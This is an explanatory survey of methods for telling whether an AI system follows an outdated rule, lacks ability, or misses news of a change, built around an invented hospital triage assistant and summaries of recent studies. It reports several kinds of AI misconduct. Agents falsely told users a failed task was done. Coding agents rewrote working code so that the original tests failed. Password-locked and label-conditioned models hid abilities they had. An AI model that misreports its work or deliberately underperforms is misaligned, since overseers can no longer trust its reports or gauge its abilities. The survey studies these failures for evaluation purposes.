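*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied whether an old goal survives further training. The researchers trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained 96 of them again with a new target. Each agent then faced unfamiliar mazes containing two objects. The researchers recorded which object it reached first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps, which would be a sign of breakdown.

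The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted which option the agents chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Features of the first target still attracted the agents after the second stage, even if the second target didn't have them. Retraining a system for new conditions may therefore leave some of the old preference in place. The experiment used small mazes and one type of network, and trained each agent only once, so it can't show how strong this effect is in large language models.

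Arghal and colleagues, who found that a language model was drawn to a useless key, also tested it with a key that it needed. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model could clearly do the task, but the key still influenced it. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

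Other errors in the same study looked more like a lack of ability. The model chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. The researchers used its internal activity to estimate a map of where it located itself and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map. The map is rough, but it suggests that the model often headed for the right goal using inaccurate information about where things were. Someone who saw only the moves could have concluded that the model was pursuing the wrong goal.

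### Requesting the new behaviour

The simplest test of ability is to ask for the new behaviour directly. The examiner of the triage assistant could add the instruction "Judge by the clinical signs alone and ignore how the patient arrived." Unlike a change notice, this instruction specifies what to do without mentioning that anything has changed.

It often helps to ask for one part of the task on its own. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) had models estimate the heights of blocks from unreliable measurements, which the models could repeat without limit. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when the estimate was one step in building a tower. One wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but didn't do so. Testing that model only on tower building would have understated its ability to measure.

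To express how much of its ability a system uses, Everitt and colleagues compare its actual performance with what they would expect if it used its abilities fully:

share of ability used = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

They estimate "full use" by simulating the whole task from the results on its parts. An examiner can use a simpler version that replaces full use with performance on request. Suppose the examiner reruns the ambulance versions of the 100 invented notes, with and without the instruction.

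| Invented figures: ambulance notes flagged "urgent", out of 100 | Serious signs | Minor signs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 97 | 90 | 53.5% |
| Asked to go by clinical signs | 91 | 14 | 88.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the assistant ordinarily uses

(53.5 − 50) / (88.5 − 50) = 0.09

or about 9% of the ability that it shows on request. It can do what is needed, and the examiner can go on to ask why it doesn't.

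A failed request is harder to interpret, because the assistant may lack the ability, may have misunderstood the instruction, or may respond to the word "ambulance" too strongly for an instruction to override. The examiner can delete the line about how each patient arrived and try again, or ask the assistant to list the clinical signs before judging them. If the assistant sorts the patients correctly without that line, it has the ability.

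### Matching difficulty and repeating attempts

The new cases may simply be harder than the old ones. If the new ambulance service mainly brings elderly patients with several illnesses, we should expect more errors. A fair test uses equally difficult cases in both conditions. The invented notes do this because they differ only in the line about arrival. Arghal and colleagues did something similar by rotating and mirroring their grids, which left the difficulty unchanged. The model did about equally well on both versions.

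*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used the same questions under two labels, so both sets were equally difficult. The researchers trained a language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. Because the questions were identical, the model must still have been able to answer those labelled B, and an examiner could have shown this by changing the label to A. The experiment shows that a model can score zero on questions it is able to answer, but not how often this happens, because the researchers built the behaviour in deliberately.

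The examiner should also allow several attempts, with the request worded in different ways. If a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A program that can repair a piece of software in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of doing it at least once in 20 tries. One success is good evidence of ability, because a program is very unlikely to repair software by guessing. Even 20 failures don't prove that the program lacks the ability, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

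When there are only two possible answers, one success in several tries is little evidence of ability, because a coin tossed five times has a 97% chance of giving the right mark for a patient at least once. The examiner should therefore look at how well the triage assistant separates serious from minor cases across many notes.

### Further training as a last resort

If all of this fails, the examiner can briefly train a copy of the system on examples of the new behaviour and see how quickly the copy improves. This usually requires help from the provider. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is a milder version that needs only ordinary access.

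*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this method on language models whose real ability was known. The models did badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on good demonstrations brought them close to their full ability on every task but one, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, so poor examples can make a system look less able than it is.

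However, training can also create the ability it was meant to reveal. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a system with a hidden ability and one without it can start with the same score, and that both can improve with more data. Accuracy after training therefore doesn't show whether the system already had the ability.

The amount of training needed is a better clue. Four yes-or-no labels have only 16 possible combinations, far too little information to teach emergency medicine from scratch. If four labels are enough for the triage assistant to start sorting ambulance patients well, it almost certainly had most of the skill already, but if it needs thousands, the training may have taught it the skill. The examiner can check by training a comparable model known to lack the skill on the same examples. If both learn equally fast, the comparison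 gives no evidence that the assistant already had some of the skill.

Slow learning doesn't prove that the system lacks the ability, either. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that models took longer to learn a task if they lacked a closely related ability, but that misleading cues in the training examples also slowed them down. The examples for the triage assistant should therefore include equal numbers of serious and minor cases among ambulance patients, and the same among walk-ins. Otherwise the copy could keep judging severity by how patients arrived.

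The examiner also has to choose carefully what to test after training. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled the same set of questions with different years and built a model that mostly refused those labelled later than 2024. Training it on questions labelled 2025 made it answer those, and training it on questions labelled 2026 did the same for 2026. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero in both cases. Testing only the 2027 questions would have suggested that training had revealed no ability.

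### When a wrong goal and a lost ability occur together

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that the two faults are often hard to separate in practice, because a system with the wrong goal may also lose the ability to do its job. Hadshar's example is an image classifier that learned to call skin tumours malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. It fails to predict malignancy on more varied pictures, which can be described either as competently detecting rulers or as being unable to recognise cancer.

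There is good reason to expect the two together, because if a cue gives the right answer often enough, training gives the system little reason to learn anything else. Brown and Young saw a related effect in their mazes. When the second target shared a feature with the first, the agents came to value the second target's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. The ambulance cue could likewise have kept the triage assistant from learning much about clinical signs, in which case the old rule would have caused the missing ability.

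Hadshar adds that systems with badly wrong goals are unlikely to be deployed if they also lack the ability, presumably because people would notice their failures. This is less reassuring for outdated heuristics. The triage assistant was deployed while its rule still worked, so nobody had a reason to notice what it couldn't do.

The objection is a good reason to judge the system's ability separately for each kind of case. Suppose that the invented assistant, when asked to go by clinical signs, sorts injuries well but does no better than chance on chest pain. Then it lacks the ability to judge chest pain, and a notice about ambulances won't correct its errors there. Its errors on injuries still need an explanation.

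## Checking whether the system notices the change or looks for it

A triage assistant that can judge ambulance patients by their clinical signs may still follow the old rule because it hasn't noticed that ambulances now bring in minor cases. The examiner has to find out whether information about the change reached the system and, if not, whether the system could have found it. The information may be unavailable, so that nothing the system can read contains it. It may be available but not sought, as when a notice sits in a folder that the system could open but doesn't. Or it may be in view but unused, so that the system has the text in its input and still acts as before.

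| | What the log contains | Answer to a direct question about the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | Any searches return nothing about the change | Wrong or "don't know" |
| Available but not sought | No search or file read that could reveal the change | Right, because the question prompts a search |
| In view but unused | The information, followed by an action that fits the old rule | Often right |

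Searches, file reads, and checks before and after acting are useful signs, but a raw count of them can mislead. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of AI agents in public-service scenarios, 27.3% of all steps were spent re-reading files. When the agents had an explicit task, they produced a document in 86% of runs but opened the files with the relevant records in only 50%. The examiner should therefore find when the system first reads the page or file that contains news of the change, and check whether it does so before it acts.

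Some providers don't release search logs. An examiner can instead put the news on a page and count the visits to it.

### Asking about a change directly and indirectly

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests whether AI systems with web search look for recent events that the user hasn't mentioned. It tests for outdated facts rather than outdated heuristics, but the examiner faces the same problem. The test uses 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office that occurred between February and June 2026, taken from the public database Wikidata.

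Each event has a direct question and an indirect one. The direct question might be whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, is alive. The indirect question might ask for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages. It doesn't mention Hoare. He used to be an obvious suggestion, but recommending him is now a mistake.

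A system could leave Hoare out by chance rather than because he had died. To guard against this, Phukan and colleagues asked each model every indirect question three times with search switched off, and kept a question for that model only if the model recommended the person all three times. For Claude Opus 4.7, this left only 935 of 10,390 questions about deaths. The filter also removes most questions about events already covered in a model's training data, which matters because four of the eight providers don't say when their training data ends.

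The filter doesn't remove luck entirely. A model that recommends somebody 80% of the time has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing, and will then leave the person out in one run in five without having discovered anything. This may make the models look slightly better than they are. An examiner using this method can measure the effect by asking the surviving questions again with search still off.

The researchers tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort, which is roughly how much a model works through before answering. Six of them also ran with their provider's own search tool:

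| Right answers about deaths, own search tool | Low effort: direct | Low effort: indirect | High effort: direct | High effort: indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.0% | 58.5% | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 57.5% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 54.0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 21.0% | 30.0% | 100% | 72.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 85.0% | 32.5% | 86.0% | 34.5% |
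| GLM-5.1 | 98.0% | 58.5% | 98.5% | 64.5% |

The median fall from direct to indirect questions was 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For departures from office, the median falls were 18.7 and 15.0 points, respectively.

The direct questions serve as the control. At high effort, accuracy on the direct questions about deaths was at least 96.5% in 13 of 14 combinations of model and search tool, so the news was available and the models could find it. Qwen3.7-Max at low effort usually got even the direct questions wrong, so its 30% on the indirect questions is weak evidence about whether it notices changes.

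All eight models also ran with a common search tool that recorded every query. This let the researchers sort the failures by what the model had done before answering:

- It had evidence of the change and made the outdated recommendation anyway. One model recommended the former quarterback Craig Morton after a search had returned a report of his death.
- It asked the right question but found nothing conclusive. Another model searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025" and found articles about his 104th birthday. He had died in February 2026.
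- It searched for something that might have revealed the change indirectly, such as whether a film-maker was still active.
- It made no search, or only unrelated ones. One model ran four searches about landscapes drawn on iPads and recommended David Hockney without checking whether he was alive.

When the change was a death, models either didn't search or searched for something unrelated in at least 75% of failures, for 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort. When the change was a departure from office, missing, unrelated and indirect searches together made up a median of 50% of failures. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because officeholders change routinely.

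Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 68% of the questions about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time at low effort and 78% at high effort. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 94.5% with higher effort. Across the seven models with results at both levels, higher effort reduced failures with missing or unrelated searches by an average of 28.9 percentage points and raised accuracy by 28.1, so almost all the improvement came from looking for the change more often.

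The common set-up also gave every model the current date and told it to search whenever a fact might have changed since its training. The failures happened despite that instruction. To follow it, a model first has to recognise that its answer depends on somebody being alive.

### Experience that stops agents from checking

A system can also stop looking for changes because its old method has worked. Xu and colleagues, whose agents kept using software in the old way after it changed, measured this by giving agents with three different histories the same final task. Agents in the no-experience arm had done no earlier task. Those in the valid arm had completed a similar task on the same version of the software, and those in the out-of-date arm had completed that similar task on a different version.

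The software consisted of a small calendar, a task list and a mail program. In one change, the calendar's field for participants went from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted a request with the old field but ignored its contents, so it stored a meeting with no participants and gave no error. Six models had these success rates:

| Success on the final task | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
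|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, new fields named only there | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation, new fields also listed in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete documentation, a number changes its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

In the no-experience arm, the same models had no habit to rely on and succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks with the same tools and documentation. This shows that the new version isn't too hard and that the complete documentation is usable. The valid arm rules out the possibility that a longer conversation confuses the agents, which leaves the outdated experience as the explanation for the failures.

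The no-experience arm is weaker evidence when the documentation is incomplete. That documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, so agents could read that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not which end is highest. Agents without experience often had to guess, and they succeeded 63% of the time. Experienced agents succeeded 23% of the time, which shows that the old habit did worse than those guesses, but not that agents overlooked something they could have read before acting. They could have found the mistake only afterwards, by opening the stored task, which displayed the priority in words.

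If the heuristic is stored in a conversation or a memory file, an examiner can create a no-experience arm by starting a fresh copy of the system without that conversation or file. A heuristic learned in training can't be removed this way. The closest substitute is to ask the system a direct question, as *BlindToChange* does.

According to the logs, the failures came about because agents with experience rarely searched the documentation before their first change. They did so in at most 6% of runs, whether their experience was valid or out of date. Agents without experience did so in every run where only the documentation named the fields, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. The experienced agents referred to the earlier task in their written reasoning about equally often when their experience was valid (24% of runs with any text) and when it was out of date (25%),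 so there was no sign that they noticed a difference.

Checking afterwards made a large difference. In the runs where the tool's definition was complete enough to list the current fields, 97 agents made the old mistake and then read back what the software had stored, and 94 of them succeeded. Of the 184 that made the mistake and didn't read it back, 183 failed. Almost all the failed agents told the user the job was done (347 of 348 with complete documentation and 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation), so an examiner who relied on those final messages would have missed almost all the failures.

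More practice made the agents check less. Their success rate after the change was 46% with one earlier task, 33% with three and 26% with ten, while the share of runs in which they searched the documentation fell from 4% to zero.

### What helped the agents

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the final task. The figures below are for agents with out-of-date experience. A model call is one round of output from the model.

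| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Model calls per task | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | – |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 | – |
| Same instruction next to the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% |
| Documentation itself next to the request | 99% | 2.9 | – |
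| Documentation in the standing instructions | 54% | 3.5 | – |
| Software returns what it has stored | 79% | 4.6 | – |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% |

The position of an instruction mattered as much as its content. Agents obeyed the standing instruction in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. When the same instruction was next to the request, every agent searched. Searching didn't help when the documentation lacked the answer. In those cases, only reading back the result made much difference, and it took 10.6 model calls per task.

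Returning the stored result automatically means the agent doesn't have to ask for it, but the agent still has to use it. In 59 of the 77 failures that remained under this remedy, the agent received a visibly wrong result and did nothing about it.

When the old habit was in a memory file, the gap between valid and out-of-date experience was 27 points. Adding a label with the software version reduced the gap to 20, and putting the current documentation next to the file reduced it to 10.

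When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that read back the result, agents copied that step and succeeded 88% of the time after the change. Agents that had done the earlier task on their own succeeded only 46% of the time. An examiner should therefore let the system build up its own history, because the system may copy from a prewritten one the check that the examiner is testing for.

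The software was small and changed only one detail at a time, and the agents ran in a minimal program with no built-in checking steps. Commercial agents with such steps may do better.

### Would looking have helped?

If the log contains no search, the examiner still doesn't know whether a search would have changed the outcome. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested this by forcing agents to look. The agents inherited six one-line memories from earlier work. One recorded that a discount had lost customers and should never be used again, but a later record had withdrawn this ban. Before deciding, each agent could inspect the sources of two memories.

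The agents inspected the source of the ban in about one case in five. When they chose both checks themselves, 34 of 150 decisions fitted the current record. When Nakayashiki replaced one of their two checks with an inspection of the ban's source, 145 of 150 did. The agents could use the information once they had it, so the main fault was that they hadn't sought it. Forcing the check required knowing which memory was out of date, so the method can diagnose the fault but not fix it.

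A system that is allowed only a few checks can seem less inclined to look for changes than it is. When agents were allowed four checks instead of two, they selected the outdated memory to check 88.7% of the time. A later experiment kept the limit at two checks but added one sentence of advice to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action. This raised the rate of correct decisions by 89 points, although the advice didn't name the outdated memory.

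### Information in view but unused

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where the system has already received evidence of the change. Its 400 scenarios are long conversations in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The system then gets three kinds of question: whether the user still cycles to work, what the user's commute should be this week, and how to maintain the bike "since the user rides every day".

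The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall.

| Right answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Asked whether the old fact holds | Request that depends on the new fact | Request that assumes the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| New remark concerns the same fact | 92% | 71% | 30% |
| New remark affects the old fact indirectly | 69% | 55% | 14% |

Some of the indirect cases require a difficult inference. In one, a user who lived in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the system has to infer that the user has moved. A system that fails may lack the ability to make that inference. But the model made the inference in 92% of the simpler scenarios when asked directly, so the inference alone can't explain why it scored 30% when the question assumed the old fact. An examiner who phrases test questions in terms of the old rule should expect more outdated answers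 because of the phrasing alone.

Separate memory software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. LightMem, the best existing memory program in the test, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions. Even then, 56.1% of its answers were wrong, and for requests that assumed the old fact, 99.0% were wrong. When LightMem stored a new remark, it often found the outdated entry but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating.

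Chao and colleagues built an alternative, CUPMem, which checks older entries when new information arrives to see whether they still hold. It raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. But on ordinary requests that depended on the new fact, it got only 32% right in one kind of scenario and 43% in the other. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) traces those failures to the answering stage and proposes marking the assumptions behind each draft answer as valid, stale or unknown.

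Agents can also overlook useful information they come across. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three standard tests. In AppWorld, a test of everyday digital tasks, agents saw a description of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts, but used it in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided the command because it looked like cheating, so they may have missed it less often than these figures suggest. In a test of command-line tasks, more reasoning raised the share of discovered solutions that one model used from 18% to 46%.

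A system doesn't necessarily register news of a change just because the news is in its input. If it still follows its old rule, it may have registered the news and kept the rule anyway, or it may have passed over the news as it would any other line of text.

### When not looking is sensible

A defender of the system can reply that most things haven't changed since yesterday, and that checking everything would be slow and expensive. Phukan and colleagues accept much of this. For example, someone recommending a speaker assumes that the speaker is alive, still works in the field and can travel, and each candidate who fails a check has to be replaced by another who also needs checking.

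Checking can also make results worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search improves accuracy on answerable questions but makes models less likely to decline unanswerable ones. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) finds that models overuse even relevant tools. In an AppWorld experiment from *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), checking every remembered fact before acting reduced the share of runs with harmful actions from 19.5% to 8.5%, but cut task success from 35.5% to 11.0%. A selective method had a harm rate of 10.0% and a success rate of 28.0%.

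Current models aren't good at judging when a check is due. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models' decisions about whether to look something up again with people's judgments of whether enough time had passed. Even when every message had a visible timestamp, no model scored above 65% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The models sometimes trusted old results and sometimes repeated searches needlessly.

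Wang and colleagues point out that a check is worth paying for only if it could change what the system does. Suppose, in an invented case, that an address has a 10% chance of being wrong and that a misdirected parcel would cost $100. The expected loss is $10. A perfect check doesn't change that average if the agent sends the parcel regardless:

0.10 × $100 + 0.90 × $0 = $10

But if the agent holds the parcel only when a check shows the address is wrong, and holding it costs $5, the expected loss falls to 0.10 × $5 = $0.50. Without a check, the agent's cheapest choice would be to hold the parcel and lose $5, so the check is worth up to $5 − $0.50 = $4.50. Sending a $1 parcel of leaflets to a wrong address would lose only $1, which is less than the $5 cost of holding it, so the agent would send it whatever the check showed, and the check is worth nothing.

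The same reasoning seems to excuse the triage assistant. Suppose the invented hospital sees 100 patients a day, an outdated rule costs it $500 a day, and looking for news costs $10. An outdated rule then costs $5 per patient, so a $10 check for the sake of one patient wouldn't pay even if the rule had certainly failed. But one check also serves all the patients who come after. If c is the cost of a check, T the number of days between checks, λ the daily chance of a change and L the daily loss from an outdated rule, the average cost per day is about

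c / T + λ × L × T / 2

The second term has T / 2 because a change falls, on average, halfway between two checks. With one chance in 1,000 of a change each day:

| Invented figures, dollars per day | Checking | Using an outdated rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for every patient | 1,000.00 | 0.00 | 1,000.00 |
| Check every day | 10.00 | 0.25 | 10.25 |
| Check every week | 1.43 | 1.75 | 3.18 |
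| Check every 30 days | 0.33 | 7.50 | 7.83 |

The cheapest interval between checks is √(2c / λL) = √(20 / 0.5), or about 6 days. If changes were ten times rarer, it would be 20 days. The defence is therefore right about any single patient, but it doesn't justify never checking, because an unnoticed change keeps costing $500 a day. The examiner should judge the assistant by its log over several weeks, not by whether it checked before one decision. If the assistant keeps no memory between patients, it can't follow such a schedule, and the hospital would have to run the check and give the assistant the result.

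### The triage assistant's log

The hypothetical assistant reads only the intake record, which contains no information about the new ambulance service. Its failure to notice the change is therefore not evidence of stubbornness.

Suppose the hospital then installs a version of the assistant that can open a folder of staff bulletins. One bulletin reports that ambulances now bring in many patients with minor complaints. The examiner first asks the assistant directly whether the mix of ambulance patients has changed, repeating the question 100 times. The assistant opens the bulletin and answers correctly 97 times. The examiner then gives it 100 ordinary notes about ambulance patients with minor signs, without mentioning any change.

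| Invented figures | Notes | Wrongly marked "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the bulletin first | 8 | 2 |
| Did not open it | 92 | 83 |

The assistant can find the bulletin but rarely looks for it, and it made 83 of its 85 errors on notes where it hadn't looked. The eight notes where it did look are too few to show how well it uses the bulletin. They may also be unusual, for instance because they named the new service and so prompted the search. To find out how the assistant uses the bulletin, the examiner has to show it the bulletin with every note.

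## Checking whether behaviour changes once the system is told or shown

The triage assistant rarely opened the bulletin about the new ambulance service, so the examiner now includes the news with every note. If the assistant then stops marking minor ambulance patients "urgent", it was probably missing the information. But comparing copies with and without the news doesn't rule out other explanations. Extra text can change a model's answers whatever it contains, and a system may stop using its old rule because it was told of a change, whether or not the change is real.

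### Four arms

The examiner gives the same notes to identical copies of the system, each starting afresh, in four arms:

- **No notice.** This arm shows how often the old rule still decides the output.
- **True notice.** The notice states exactly what has changed, without saying what to do about it.
- **Irrelevant notice.** A notice of the same length, in the same place, reports something that has no bearing on urgency, such as new parking charges. If behaviour changes as much here as after the true notice, the extra text caused the change and the news did not.
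- **False notice.** The wording is the same as in the true notice, but the copy works at a hospital where nothing has changed, and it can see evidence of that. This arm shows whether the system weighs evidence or obeys any announcement.

The test with the false notice must also give the system evidence that contradicts the notice. Without that evidence, the system has good reason to believe what the hospital tells it, so following the notice would show very little.

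The true notice has to give the details, because a vague one, like the update announcement in *Experience Rot*, mainly tests whether the system looks up the details. A second irrelevant notice that mentions ambulances, for instance one saying that they now use the north entrance, helps show whether the word alone changed the assistant's behaviour.

### The triage assistant after a notice

The examiner uses the invented hospital's 100 notes on ambulance patients with minor signs. The true notice says that ambulances now bring in many people with minor complaints and that most ambulance patients are no longer urgent. Below it are last month's figures, with 30% of ambulance patients urgent. The false notice has the same wording, but its figures come from a hospital where 80% were urgent, as before. Each note goes through each arm once.

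| Invented figures | Minor ambulance patients marked "urgent", out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 90 |
| Irrelevant notice | 89 |
| True notice | 40 |
| False notice, nothing has changed | 45 |

The irrelevant notice made almost no difference, so the information in the true notice caused the drop from 90 errors to 40. Missing information therefore accounts for 50 of the 90 errors.

The examiner then asks each copy that received the true notice whether the mix of ambulance patients has changed, and how. In 95 of the 100 runs, the copy describes the change correctly. At most 5 of the 40 remaining errors can come from runs that failed this question, so at least

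40 − 5 = 35

runs marked a minor patient "urgent" and then described the change correctly. These are the possible cases of adherence. They are only possible cases because the notice was still in the input when the question came. A correct answer shows that the copy could find and restate the news, but not that it used the news when it marked the patient.

The examiner has to ask the question after the copy gives its mark, because asking first could remind the copy of the notice and change the mark. A smaller problem with asking afterwards is that the copy may adjust its answer to fit the mark. To check for this, the examiner can ask separate copies that have read the same notice and note but haven't marked anything. Their answers can't show which individual runs went wrong, but they should be right about as often as the answers given after marking, if the marks aren't affecting those answers.

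The false notice makes the assistant's response to the true one look less impressive. It cut the number of "urgent" marks by half, although the figures directly below it contradicted it. The results of the true and false notices differ by 5 points, with a standard error of about 7, so there is no sign that the figures had any effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the examiner would need this many notes in each arm:

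n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

"Can wait" happens to be right for all these patients at both hospitals, so the false notice improves the assistant's score here. The examiner should also run the notes of ambulance patients with serious signs through all four arms, because these are the patients the notice could endanger. If it made the assistant stop flagging heart attacks, it would only have replaced one crude rule with another.

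### Coding agents and outdated instruction files

Developers often keep a file called AGENTS.md that tells coding agents how to work on a project. The file can become outdated as the code changes, which makes it close to a false notice. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) measured whether agents' choices followed the outdated file or the existing code. Claude Code's choices matched the existing code 7.5% of the time, and Codex CLI's matched it 0.8% of the time. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the file. When the researchers restored the project's original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 cases.

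Adding one sentence raised the agreement with the code to 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex CLI, and both agents then reported the conflicts they had found in every run. This shows that the agents could compare the file with the code. Their earlier choices may still have been reasonable, because an instruction file carries the developers' authority and could describe how they want the code to look in future. A system has less reason to obey a bulletin that only reports a fact. Since one sentence had such a large effect, an examiner should try several wordings of the false notice before concluding that a system obeys any announcement.

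### Software interfaces that changed after training

Programming libraries regularly replace or alter their functions, and a model trained before such a change has learned the old usage. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 of these changes from Python libraries. Of these, 45 dropped a function or advised against using it, 128 modified one, and 97 added one. The researchers asked 11 models to write example code for each change, first with a short description of it and then with the full documentation as well.

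| Average of 11 models | Short description | Description and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that adopted at least part of the change | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Share of that code that ran | 42.55% | 66.36% |

With only the short description, a quarter of the answers did not reflect the change. Documentation removed most of these failures. CodeLlama-13B, for example, adopted the replacements for dropped functions 15.56% of the time with a description and 88.89% of the time with documentation. Its low rate with the description came mostly from lacking the details needed to use the new function, not from a fixed preference for the old one.

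With the best set-up, which also told the models to reason step by step and check their own code, 195 of 2,970 answers didn't adopt the change at all. Only 32 of those (16.4%) used solely the old interface, and another 12.3% mixed old and new. Most of the apparent persistence was therefore due to other errors. Another 42.1% of the 195 answers left out what the update required, and many of the rest used functions that don't exist.

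The 16.4% figure is probably too low. In one answer counted as an omission, GPT-4o mini was told to use the new function numpy.unique_values but called the older numpy.unique. Other omissions used the right function but ignored a change to its parameters, which could also be an old habit. Even if every omission and every mixture counts as persistence, the total is 138 answers, less than 5% of the code the models wrote in that set-up. Old habits may also explain some of the wrong parameters in code that did adopt the change, though nearly half of the failures to run were unrelated to the update.

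The study had no arm without a notice. Many of the recommended replacements were already in the libraries when the models were trained, so the models might have used some of them without being told. The study also didn't test a false notice, so the results don't show whether the models would have adopted an invented change just as readily.

The models are also old, since Ashik and colleagues deliberately chose ones whose training data ended before December 2023. The strongest was GPT-4o mini. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested newer agents with "skills" (written guides to a task) from before and after the guides' maintainers revised them. On 80 tasks where the revision added a rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action 62% of the time with the old guide and 81% with the new one. Devstral, an open model for coding, improved by 36 points. Tests need an arm without a notice, like the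 old guide here, because anyone who saw only Sonnet's 81% would credit all of it to the new rule. In the remaining 19% of cases, Sonnet may have persisted with its old behaviour or simply failed to complete the step.

Stronger models often suspect a change before anyone mentions one. *Update from Hell* (2026) tested agents on 203 software upgrades in which changes to a library broke existing code. Agents running GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly considered a breaking change as the cause in 80% to 94% of tasks, depending on the program that ran the model, compared with 37% to 75% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 agents inspected the library's code in at least 74% of tasks but looked at documentation or release notes in no more than 48%. These counts don't measure whether the agents then gave up the old usage.

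Success rates alone can't settle that question. The agents in *SWE-Chain* (2026), which had to carry software packages through a series of releases, resolved 44.8% of the required changes on average, but the rest may have been too difficult. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models the exact version of every library they had to use, but two small models, CodeGemma-7B and CodeLlama-13B, wrote working code on the first attempt in fewer than 1% of tasks. A version number indicates that something may differ but not what, and models this small may have been unable to do the tasks in any version.

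### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

Changing a condition in a well-known puzzle tests whether a model follows the new condition or repeats the answer it learned. In the classic rabbit puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. One reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci numbers anyway. In another case, a model treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typing error.

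The researchers wrote 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems. They wanted to separate models that had missed the new condition from models that had noticed it and gone back to the familiar solution. A second language model therefore read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judged whether they reflected the altered condition. The main score counts only the answers that passed this check:

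score = (right answers that reflect the condition) / (all answers that reflect the condition)

Several of the models can run with or without "thinking", meaning a long stretch of written reasoning before the answer.

| Altered puzzles | Answers that reflect the new condition | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 84% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 96% | 38% |
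| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 89% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 94% | 70% |
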